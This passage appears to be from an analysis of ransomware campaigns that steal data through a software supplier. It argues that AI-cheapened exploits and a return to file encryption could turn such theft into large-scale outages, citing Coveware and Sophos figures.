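Two changes could turn this kind of theft into an outage. First, AI could make the exploits cheap. The exploit for the first campaign reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, which kept most criminals out. At a much lower price, other gangs should start similar campaigns, and there should be many more than one a year. Second, gangs could go back to scrambling files, because theft alone seems to be earning less. Coveware estimates that nearly a quarter of the victims paid in the first campaign, but companies have since become less willing to pay to keep stolen data secret. Sophos found that scrambling was already becoming more common before Mythos appeared. If a gang scrambled the files of hundreds of a supplier's customers at once, it would cause a large-scale outage.
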